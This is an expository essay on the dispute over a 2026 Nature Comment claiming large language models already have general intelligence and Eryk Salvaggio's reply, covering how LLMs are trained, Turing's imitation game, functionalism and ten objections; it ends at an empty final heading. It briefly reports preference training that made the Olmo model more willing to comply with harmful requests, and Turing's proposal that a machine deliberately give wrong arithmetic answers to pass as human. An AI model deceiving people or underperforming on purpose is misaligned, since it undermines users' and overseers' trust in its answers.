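# Functionalism, the Claim in Nature That AGI Has Arrived, and Eryk Salvaggio's Critique

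## The two texts and the systems they are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad, human-level cognitive ability. Two texts from February 2026 disagree about whether such a machine already exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Nature* on 2 February, argues that it does, in the form of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these networks to predict the next piece of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) replied on 9 February with *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, in the online publication *Tech Policy Press*. He argues that the claim rests on functionalism, a theory about what mental states are, and that LLMs produce intelligent-seeming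 text without thought. He disputes what the models' performance is evidence of, without claiming that they are useless.

### The authors

*Nature* invited the article as a Comment, a format for opinion, and printed it on pages 36 to 40 of volume 650. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks studies ethical, psychological and policy questions about AI. Erika Johnson, writing about the Comment for their university, the University of California San Diego, reports that the four had debated the question over the preceding year. In the Comment, they survey existing evidence and answer objections. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported on it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and in the discussion under that report a sympathetic reader,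 Martin Peterson, reminded others that the Comment is not a peer-reviewed paper.

Bergen is also a researcher at Goodfire, according to the non-profit AI developer Ai2 (2026). Goodfire does interpretability research, which means examining a model's internal computation and altering it to see what changes. This is relevant to the dispute because it means at least one of the four studies how these systems work internally. He acknowledges that such research has explained little so far. Johnson quotes him as saying of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful."

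Salvaggio researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge and is affiliated with a research group on machine visual culture at the Max Planck Institute in Rome. *Tech Policy Press*, where he was a fellow in 2025, published his essay under the label "Perspective", so it is also an opinion piece. Neither text reports a new experiment.

### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. The software then samples one token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop that yields one token at a time.

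Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens could come next. The probabilities in the second column are invented.

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| mug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 0.5, it squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the probability of "cup" becomes 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. A low temperature makes the output more predictable, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. If the draw produces "sink", the network must continue a sentence about someone throwing tea away. The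 loop never goes back to change a token, though later text can correct an earlier mistake.

The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Developers first set these weights by pretraining the network on an enormous body of text. At each position, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network assigns to the token that actually comes next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the error would be −ln 0.30, or about 1.20, if the real sentence ended in "mug", but only 0.51 if it ended in "cup".

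*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the goal of pretraining as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it, over the whole body of text. This applies maximum likelihood, a much older statistical method that Hanada (2026) introduces in *Deep Learning for Physicists* with the example of a coin. If the coin lands heads in 17 of 20 tosses, the best estimate of its chance of heads is 0.85, because that value makes the observed result most probable. Pretraining likewise adjusts an LLM's weights to make the training text as probable as possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

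Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both patterns occur in what people write. Developers therefore fine-tune it on pairs of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

The source of the reward matters for the dispute, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) contrasts two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which scores new responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output against a reference answer, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain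 of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages of training, and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone.

Salvaggio calls an LLM a set of numerical rules that shifts words "to their most plausible neighbors." That is a fair summary of pretraining. It also describes a real weakness of training on human feedback, since raters can prefer an answer that only sounds right. It describes training on checkable answers less accurately, because a plausible but wrong answer gets no reward there.

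He also says that engineers design LLMs for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists, but training can change a model in ways that nobody designed. Ai2 recounts how Goodfire traced the effects of preference training on Olmo, Ai2's own open model, back to individual examples. The training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, in part because some examples marked the compliant response as the better one. It also had an effect that nobody had designed or thought to test for, making the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

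### Turing's imitation game

Both texts go back to the mathematician Alan Turing. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought it absurd to settle this by the ordinary meaning of the words, which would require something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man replaces the woman as the machine's opponent, which is closer to the version most people now have in mind, where a judge tries to tell a person from a computer. Turing was asking about imaginable computers, not those of 1950. He predicted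 that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing did not say that thinking consists in winning the game. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion," although he expected that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) reads the game as a way of judging intelligence rather than a test for it. He adds that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests with different rules. The March 2025 experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time belongs to this family. Salvaggio writes that, by the Turing test, a machine that people mistake for a person could count as intelligent,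 but this describes the popular version of the test more than Turing's own.

In his original proposal, Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, waits about thirty seconds, and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. He also conceded that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could lose the game, so losing would prove little about whether a machine can think.

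Turing also anticipated the suspicion that a machine might only repeat what it had stored. He answered the objection that a machine could produce a sonnet without knowing it had written one by pointing to the oral examination. An examiner asks a candidate why this word and not another, to find out whether the candidate understands the subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion." Turing thought that satisfactory, sustained answers to such questions would be hard to dismiss as a trick. He had no occasion to consider whether they would be equally hard to dismiss in a machine trained on a vast store of human answers.

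### AGI, functionalism and behaviorism

The term AGI is much younger than Turing's paper, and people use it for different things. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, it became popular among computer scientists who found the work in their field too narrow. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, quoted by a reader at Daily Nous, of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." They then explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, meaning competence in many domains and strong performance within each. They treat humans as a clear example of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear example of something that lacks it.

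Other writers set a higher or different standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, treat flexibility in the real world as the historical core of the idea and high scores on standard tests as a poor substitute. The term has also had contractual force. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under an agreement Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI would affect Microsoft's rights to the technology, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration. A reader could therefore accept everything Chen and colleagues say about current models and still deny that the models are AGI in one of these other senses. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post on the Comment, makes the related complaint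 that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states, not because of the material that plays the role. Behaviorism is the view that having a mind, or intelligence, is only a matter of behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways.

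### What divides the two sides

The two texts have more in common than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence need not follow the human pattern, and Salvaggio supposes they would agree with him that an LLM contains no human-like thought. Both sides also accept that nobody can observe another person's thinking directly.

The two texts differ first over which theory of mind the claim needs. Salvaggio says that functionalism assumes a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. By the definitions just given, this is behaviorism. If Chen and colleagues rely on neither theory and treat behavior only as evidence, an attack on functionalism may not refute their argument.

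The quality of the evidence would then matter. Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people to be intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they argue that we should judge machines the same way. Salvaggio replies that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then treat those signs as proof of thought.

Looking inside the machine might help, but the two sides expect to find different things there. Salvaggio describes a shuffling and recombining of language. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature* replying to the Comment, holds that the way LLMs generate text already explains their behavior, with no need to infer understanding. Bergen's remark suggests otherwise, since we know the training procedure and the sampling loop but not in any detail how the abilities arise from them. Many different computations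 inside the network could fit the same description of the loop.

Salvaggio also disagrees with Chen and colleagues about how far LLMs can produce new results. He argues that new knowledge comes from an LLM only indirectly, within the limits of the prompt and through a reader's interpretation of the output. Chen and colleagues reject the view that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", systems that only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Of the points in dispute, this is the easiest to test directly, since people can give the models unsolved problems.

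Salvaggio proposes saying that a model behaves *as if* it knows the law, not that it knows it. He admits that the distinction makes little practical difference for computer code, because code either runs or does not. He thinks it matters a great deal when a model consoles a lonely person or writes about police violence. One can share that concern without accepting his view of what goes on inside the model.

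## The Nature commentary's case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen and colleagues argue by comparison with people. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists in sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Clear cases, rather than an exact threshold, show what counts as sufficient.
3. We infer that other people have it from what they say and do, without examining their brains.
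4. We should judge machines by the standard we use for people.
5. LLMs converse, reason and solve problems in many domains, often as well as human experts.
6. General intelligence explains this performance better than any rival explanation does.
7. So current LLMs have general intelligence.

Steps 3 to 6 form an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A doctor reasons this way when diagnosing measles from a rash, a fever and recent contact with someone who has the disease. The conclusion is only probable, and a better explanation can overturn it. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who rejects the commentary's conclusion, agrees in the discussion at Daily Nous that the argument has this form. He insists that the evidence must cover everything we know about the machine, including how engineers built it. He also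 objects that a big enough table of stored answers could do the tasks without any intelligence.

The Nature commentary openly assumes step 1. It calls the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent, but sets it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher writing at Daily Nous, thinks this is the important step and doubts that Turing would have taken it. Turing had a precise idea of universality for computation, in which a universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given a description of that machine. That doesn't mean he thought of intelligence the same way.

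Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and others (2026) go further and argue that human intelligence is specialized. An educated adult can do a wide range of tasks, but far from every possible task. This only slightly weakens the commentary's argument, which requires only the wide range. The argument also holds in a conditional form. Johnson quotes Chen as concluding that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," which even someone who denies that anyone has general intelligence can accept.

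The argument depends more on step 2. A pocket calculator has depth in one domain but no breadth, while someone who knows a few phrases from every science has breadth without depth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Google DeepMind researchers used the same two dimensions in 2023. Their scale has six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", according to Scientific American. The Comment offers no such scale. According to a reader who quotes it in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the Comment instead works out the concept from real and imaginary cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles." It states that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

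### What general intelligence does not require

Johnson lists four requirements for general intelligence that the Nature commentary rejects before presenting its evidence. General intelligence does not require perfection, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialty. It does not require universality either, since no individual can do every cognitive task and other species have abilities that humans lack, such as the octopus's independent control of its eight arms. It need not resemble human intelligence, because the human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture. Nor does it require superintelligence, or abilities beyond those of any human. Chen thinks that people often confuse superintelligence with general intelligence.

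Under these exclusions, a critic cannot refute the claim just by pointing to a false date or a failed puzzle, because a generally intelligent person could make the same mistake. The critic has to show that the failure would count against a person too, or explain why it should count only against a machine.

A reader at Leiter Reports complains that the Nature commentary sets a low bar when that helps its argument. The commentary does not require AI to match both number theorists in number theory and physicists in physics, because no human masters every discipline. The reader objects that no human has an LLM's memory, data or energy supply either, and would compare machines with people who have the same energy and space. The reader likens the commentary's comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

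Whether resources matter depends on how we define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), call adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong." Pei Wang, an AI researcher quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), instead defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The Comment's position matches Legg and Hutter's. That is defensible, but it means that the claim concerns what LLMs can do, regardless of the resources they use.

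### Three levels of evidence

The *Nature* commentary sorts the evidence into three increasingly demanding levels. Johnson reports that the Turing-test level covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at international olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a sympathetic magazine account, adds the proof of new theorems. The superhuman level covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The commentary holds that the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels and do not need to meet the third, since hardly any human does.

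They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this. That is true, since we don't require people to win olympiad medals. But people who have some abilities usually have others, and this may not hold for machines.

Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistical factor that accounts for this pattern *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on each test is the sum of a contribution from *g* and a part specific to that test. If the correlations of two tests with *g* are 0.8 and 0.7, the model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the tests, so a person's score on one test helps predict their score on the other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that people have debated general intelligence in AI largely without reference to this research.

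We can infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from an ordinary conversation because we have met so many people. We cannot assume that abilities are correlated in the same way in an LLM. If they are not, a high score in mathematics is weaker evidence of practical judgment in an LLM than in a person. The Nature commentary therefore needs direct tests of many abilities. Its expert level partly meets this need by covering several fields, but it does not show that the abilities left out are at the same level.

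### Why most surveyed researchers expected otherwise

In March 2025, eleven months before the Comment appeared, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the report's survey, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent worked in companies.

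Chen and colleagues give conceptual, emotional and commercial reasons why so many experts expected otherwise. They say people use "AGI" to mean different things, and some require superintelligence. Belkin tells Johnson that the subject challenges our standing as "uniquely intelligent," and he and his colleagues think fear of social upheaval leads some people to deny the possibility. They add that industry leaders often set the standard by what would be profitable.

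The conceptual explanation is the most convincing. Goldfeder, who disagrees that AGI has arrived, also finds no consensus on the term in industry or academia. The emotional explanation is weaker, because frightened people can still be right, and enthusiasts have feelings and financial interests of their own.

The survey is also less direct evidence against the Comment than it looks, because respondents made a forecast about scaling and did not assess the systems of 2026. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as skepticism about language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. A respondent could have expected progress from new training methods or had a much higher standard for AGI in mind. The result does show that most researchers in the sample were not using the Comment's "reasonable standards".

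### Ten objections and the authors' replies

The first objection is that LLMs are stochastic parrots. According to Mindplex, the Nature commentary replies that models solve new, unpublished mathematical problems and reason about cases unlike those in their training data. Several readers at Leiter Reports put the objection in statistical terms, saying that LLMs interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them.

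The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply. Suppose a program has seen 100 examples, each with one measured feature. There is a 99/101 chance, or about 98 percent, that a new example from the same source falls between the smallest and largest values already seen. If each example has 1,000 independent features, the chance of falling inside the earlier range on all of them is (99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Features of real text are not independent, but text varies in so many ways that a similar problem arises. A reader at Leiter Reports, who is less confident about human-level AI than the commentary is, makes this point and concludes that virtually everything a network does with new inputs counts as extrapolation. The parrot objection then has to mean something else, perhaps that LLMs apply only methods they have already encountered. That claim concerns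 the mathematics they produce, which has advanced a long way since February 2026.

Critics also say that LLMs lack world models, the internal representations of their surroundings that real understanding requires. The commentary replies that having a world model requires only the ability to answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen under different conditions. In this sense, someone has a model of freezing water if they can say what would happen to a full glass bottle left in a freezer, and what would change if it were half empty. Ali Hasan objects at Daily Nous that this reply conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man gives good answers in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. He says the commentary does not address it.

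Hasan has found a real gap, because the objection was about something inside the system, while the reply defines a world model by the system's answers. Under that definition, LLMs have a world model wherever they answer such questions reliably. Good answers are also evidence of a structure inside the network that represents the world, but researchers would have to look inside to confirm it.

A related objection is that LLMs understand only words. According to Mindplex, the Nature commentary argues that AI has extracted the structure of reality from human language and data. The leading models also process images, and many process sound. At Leiter Reports, a reader cites the statistician Gary Smith, who asked LLMs for a picture of a possum with its body parts labeled. They drew the possum well but put the labels in more or less random places. Another reader, who works on computer vision, thinks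 this is probably an engineering problem, because developers have often trained the visual part separately and added it afterwards.

Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, offers a better example. Law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He explains that the models learn from written decisions and so miss the unwritten reasons that often decide an appeal. This is a limit of learning from text, but law students have the same gap for much the same reason, and they are generally intelligent. The example shows that LLMs lack some knowledge that judges have, which doesn't mean they lack general intelligence.

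The Nature commentary responds to the objection that LLMs have no bodies by arguing that we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it spoke to us by radio. It also cites the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Will Conner, at Daily Nous, finds this unfair to the critics, who do not usually demand a human body. As he understands them, they think general intelligence requires getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. Hawking had a body and had dealt with the world through it all his life. Conner also notes that the alien example supports a claim about intelligence, while the commentary needs one about *general* intelligence.

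Conner's version of the objection is better than the one the Nature commentary answers, but easier for a machine to meet. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is adapting to feedback without having a body. People can test how well it adapts in unfamiliar surroundings.

The fifth objection is that LLMs lack agency. The commentary concedes that present-day models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user starts a task. It compares LLMs to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked, and argues that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but that intelligence does not require it. Conner objects that this assumes what is in dispute. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, which an oracle does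 not do.

However, forming goals is separable from pursuing them. A surveyor whose employer chooses every job still has to work out how to do it, and nobody considers the surveyor less intelligent for that. The oracle example supports the commentary's view that intelligence doesn't require forming one's own goals, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence doesn't require pursuing goals, because an oracle never has to revise a plan when something goes wrong.

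Critics also object that LLMs have no sense of self. The commentary distinguishes what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of their evolution, and a sense of self can be counted as something humans happen to have. David Duffy, at Daily Nous, compares an LLM that cannot recall earlier conversations to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and denies that such deficits rule out general intelligence.

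Another objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of data. The Nature commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as a master who took one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies at Daily Nous that the gap is too large for this comparison. She thinks a baby recognizes a pattern, while an LLM relies on sheer quantity. The chess example works for skills the learner already has, but it does not answer the objection if general intelligence includes learning new skills quickly, since the master who took ten years might also be slower to learn the next game.

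The Nature commentary says that hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is becoming less common, and that people also confidently assert false memories and perceptual illusions. Freschi thinks the word is misleading because an LLM picks the wrong statistical correlate and so makes mistakes unlike ours. Another reader at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where an answer may be weak, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. This is a better objection than counting errors because it concerns whether a system can tell what it does not know, a cognitive ability that also varies among people.

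The ninth objection is that LLMs have not brought the economic benefits one would expect of AGI. The commentary treats speed, efficiency and profit as things that may result from general intelligence but do not define it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the economic evidence does matter, and cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. But that figure is a forecast, and it depends on how firms adopt the technology as well as on what the technology can do. It would count more heavily against a claim that AI meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. The company's charter, as quoted in Scientific American, requires outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work."

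The last objection is that LLMs are too alien to count as generally intelligent, because they may solve a hard scientific problem yet miscount the letters in a word. The commentary accepts that LLMs are alien in this way but argues that it is anthropocentric to deny them general intelligence for that reason. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar ways, but conclude that we should stop placing minds on a single line from less to more intelligent.

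### Whether the definition holds

Daniel Story argues at Daily Nous that the commentary's idea of intelligence shifts. It first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve movement, it accuses them of anthropocentric bias, although its own definition took humans as the measure. Story grants that the alien on the radio might be intelligent, but by the opening definition it would not have AGI, because it lacks human abilities such as motor control.

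The Comment has two possible replies. One is that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. That reply is plausible for throwing a ball, but less so for cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which takes perception, planning and movement together. The other is that the human tasks are a starting point, later replaced by breadth and depth. This answers Story's objection and fits the Comment's use of aliens and oracles, but it loosens the tie to the common definition of AGI. A reader who had that definition in mind may feel that the Comment has answered a slightly different question.

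In *Turing cycles*, P.D. Magnus describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and warns that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one thing. So the answer to the question in the Comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. A reader at Leiter Reports makes a similar point with Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single feature in common. If aliens arrived whose favorite pastime was staring at a rock, the reader argues, we could debate forever whether that was a game, and would do better to invent a new category.

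Chen and colleagues can reply that breadth and depth describe this kind of mix of abilities. A concept can be useful and have clear cases without having an essence, as "game" does. A person clearly has general intelligence, and a calculator clearly lacks it. This reply seems right for "general intelligence", but it works less well for "human-level", the term in their title, because a system that beats experts at some tasks and does worse than a child at others has no single level to compare with ours.

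In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the preprint of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that recent claims "hinge on redefining what AGI has historically meant." They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as evidence that the original idea was flexibility. They argue that others have since weakened the standard to broad success on tests.

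Legg and Hutter also gave their definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with K = 5 has a weight of 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second gets 0.1125 + 0.0031, or about 0.116, from the two together.

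This definition gives the commentary a good reply to the charge that it lowered the threshold for general intelligence, because the definition ranks agents without setting a threshold. The definition also measures only performance. *Universal Intelligence* holds that if a system performs well in a wide range of environments, "that is all that matters," which is awkward for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also argue that we must look beyond behavior to the mechanisms that produce it. Under the definition, rewards come from the environment, so the agent need not choose its own goals.

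There was never one agreed standard to lower. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. Defenders of AI make the opposite charge, that critics raise the bar whenever a machine reaches it. Mindplex gives the example of chess, which critics dismissed as brute calculation once computers had mastered it. Before the Comment, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that an earlier generation of models had reached the bar because they had already achieved generality.

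Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition still supports part of the criticism. Their agent acts, sees what happens and acts again, and the reward it misses while learning lowers its score. An agent that adapts slowly to a new environment is therefore less intelligent by this measure, whatever the chess example suggests. Examinations and short conversations test little of this ability to adapt. In early 2026 Quattrociocchi and colleagues judged that LLMs struggled with long chains of reasoning and depended on people to set up and correct their work. These limits are matters of degree and can change from one model to the next, but they are closer to what the definition measures than an olympiad medal is.

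## Salvaggio's case that language models work without thought

Salvaggio's argument allows for models that perform very well, so a better model would not refute it, though it could overcome many of the limits that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. He says that Chen and colleagues rely on functionalism and judge LLMs by the kind of test that engineers built them to pass. He would say only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. In his account, text can seem knowledgeable with no knowledge behind it because the reader supplies the knowledge and the model returns a reworked version of what the user typed. He also thinks that calling this behavior intelligence leads people to trust it too much.

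The Nature commentary argues that general intelligence best explains what LLMs do. Salvaggio's rival explanation is his account of readers and prompts.

### Intelligence and doubt

Salvaggio finds intelligence hard to define and acknowledges that others may not share his definition. He calls intelligence "an inner state that makes discernment possible," an impulse to produce and resolve doubt. In his view, people need this doubt to weigh evidence, experience and cues from their surroundings as the world changes.

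Suppose a pharmacist reads a prescription for ten times the usual dose and doubts that it is right. She resolves the doubt by phoning the doctor and learning that he misplaced a decimal point. A colleague who fills every prescription exactly as written would do equally well on most days, because most prescriptions are correct, but only the first pharmacist notices when she has a reason to stop. If intelligence consists in noticing and resolving such doubts, a long record of correctly filled prescriptions doesn't show which of the two has it.

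An inspector could tell them apart by slipping in a wrong prescription, so doubt does affect behavior. Such a test is harder to interpret with LLMs because they have learned from text in which people express doubt. A model may write that it is unsure and go back over its work. *A Critical Vocabulary FOR Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary on Salvaggio's website Cybernetic Forests, treats this as a longer run of text resembling the language people use when solving problems.

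His definition is closer to functionalism than he suggests. He defines the state by what it does, raising doubts and settling them, and doesn't mention brains or consciousness. A functionalist could accept this definition and ask whether anything inside an LLM plays the same role.

### What behavior can show

Salvaggio describes functionalism as the view that consistently intelligent behavior is intelligence. This is closer to behaviorism, but his objection doesn't depend on the label. Chen and colleagues require depth as well as breadth, and depth excludes "merely superficial engagement." Salvaggio asks how anyone could tell deep from superficial engagement in an LLM. A system with a deep grasp of contract law might give the same answers as one with a superficial grasp, and an examiner sees only the answers. He concludes that calling the models AGI is just a choice of category. He writes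 that we could equally call them AI or word processors, and that a name is useful only if it helps us see the system clearly.

He also says that using the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it is circular. He doesn't object to design itself, and he points out that Turing's machine is also meant to trick us. Suppose that inspectors always test thermometers in a room at 20 degrees, and a manufacturer responds by making thermometers that always read 20. They would all pass, and the inspection would no longer show whether a thermometer works.

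In *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a short newsletter summary of the essay, Salvaggio calls behavior "a useless framework" for judging models that engineers design to pass behavioral tests. "Useless" is too strong, because tests that the developers did not foresee still have some value, just as the fake thermometer would fail in a cold room.

Salvaggio would instead describe only what we have observed. If an LLM passes the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, we should say that it behaves as if it knows the law. To say that it knows the law is to infer something more. But he adds that current systems do not even behave that way, and gives "valuing truth" as an example of what legal practice requires of them. A lawyer who values truth makes sure that a case exists before citing it.

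Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist, but anyone can check how often this happens, and a later model may do better. An argument that rested on such failures would weaken as models improved. The rest of Salvaggio's essay depends on a different and more durable point, that even flawless legal answers would not establish that a model knows the law.

### Where the apparent knowledge comes from

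Chen and colleagues defend learning from text by calling language "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality." Salvaggio argues that language can be compressed without knowledge, and that the reader who unpacks it treats it as if it expressed knowledge. For example, he says he could brief someone on a philosophy paper or a concept in astrophysics without having mastered either, and a listener who did not know the subject might take him for an expert.

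The example shows that fluent words are poor evidence of mastery, even when they come from a person. But the speaker must understand something of the paper to summarize it, and an expert could expose the gaps in his understanding with a few questions, which is the use Turing saw in the oral examination. To apply the example to an LLM, Salvaggio must also claim that the model has no understanding at all to draw on.

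To argue that language models work without thought, Salvaggio describes what happens inside them. The system, he says, breaks up the user's prompt, expands it through a chain of thought, passes it through the network and recompresses it into a reply that looks like a thoughtful development of the question. In his newsletter he compares this to an explosion. The model blows up the user's text and "calibrates the debris to land nearby," and the interface then presents the result as something written for the user.

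In Salvaggio's account, a human is both the first and the last node in the network, putting in an idea and then finding new meaning in what comes back. He thinks this can be valuable because rearranged words can suggest new readings of our own ideas.

Salvaggio's picture of exploding text describes other uses less well. Someone who asks for the boiling point of mercury gets a number that was not in the question. The number comes from training, which the picture leaves out. His own glossary is more complete, and lists three influences on the output: the training data, the optimization during pretraining and the later stages of training, and the content of the prompt. Once training is included, he can no longer say that the text is merely the user's own, only that the knowledge in it came from people. Most of what a student knows also came from other people.

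### Trust in a machine's judgment

Salvaggio thinks the public often takes "AGI" to mean a machine that is aware of its own knowledge. Chen and colleagues don't claim this, and by his account they stress that nobody can know an LLM's inner experience. He worries that readers will assume such awareness anyway and rely on the machine for judgment it doesn't have. A survey could test the part of his argument that concerns public opinion.

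He contrasts this reliance with the way people come to trust one another. We cannot prove that other people think, but we get to know them, examine the thinking behind their decisions, and confer until we reach conclusions together. A patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask the doctor for reasons and check them with a second doctor. Salvaggio distinguishes this shared discernment from the knowledge stored in a book or a hard drive, and from knowledge of complex rules for transforming text, which he credits to an LLM. An LLM will also give reasons on request, but he considers them more text of the same kind.

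Consolation is Salvaggio's hardest case. A lonely user may feel better after talking to a chatbot and insist that it works, while a therapist sees the same user becoming more isolated and concludes that it does not. Salvaggio says that calling the machine intelligent does not help settle the disagreement. He is right about this even if Chen and colleagues are right about AGI, because many intelligent people would make bad therapists.

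### What he concedes

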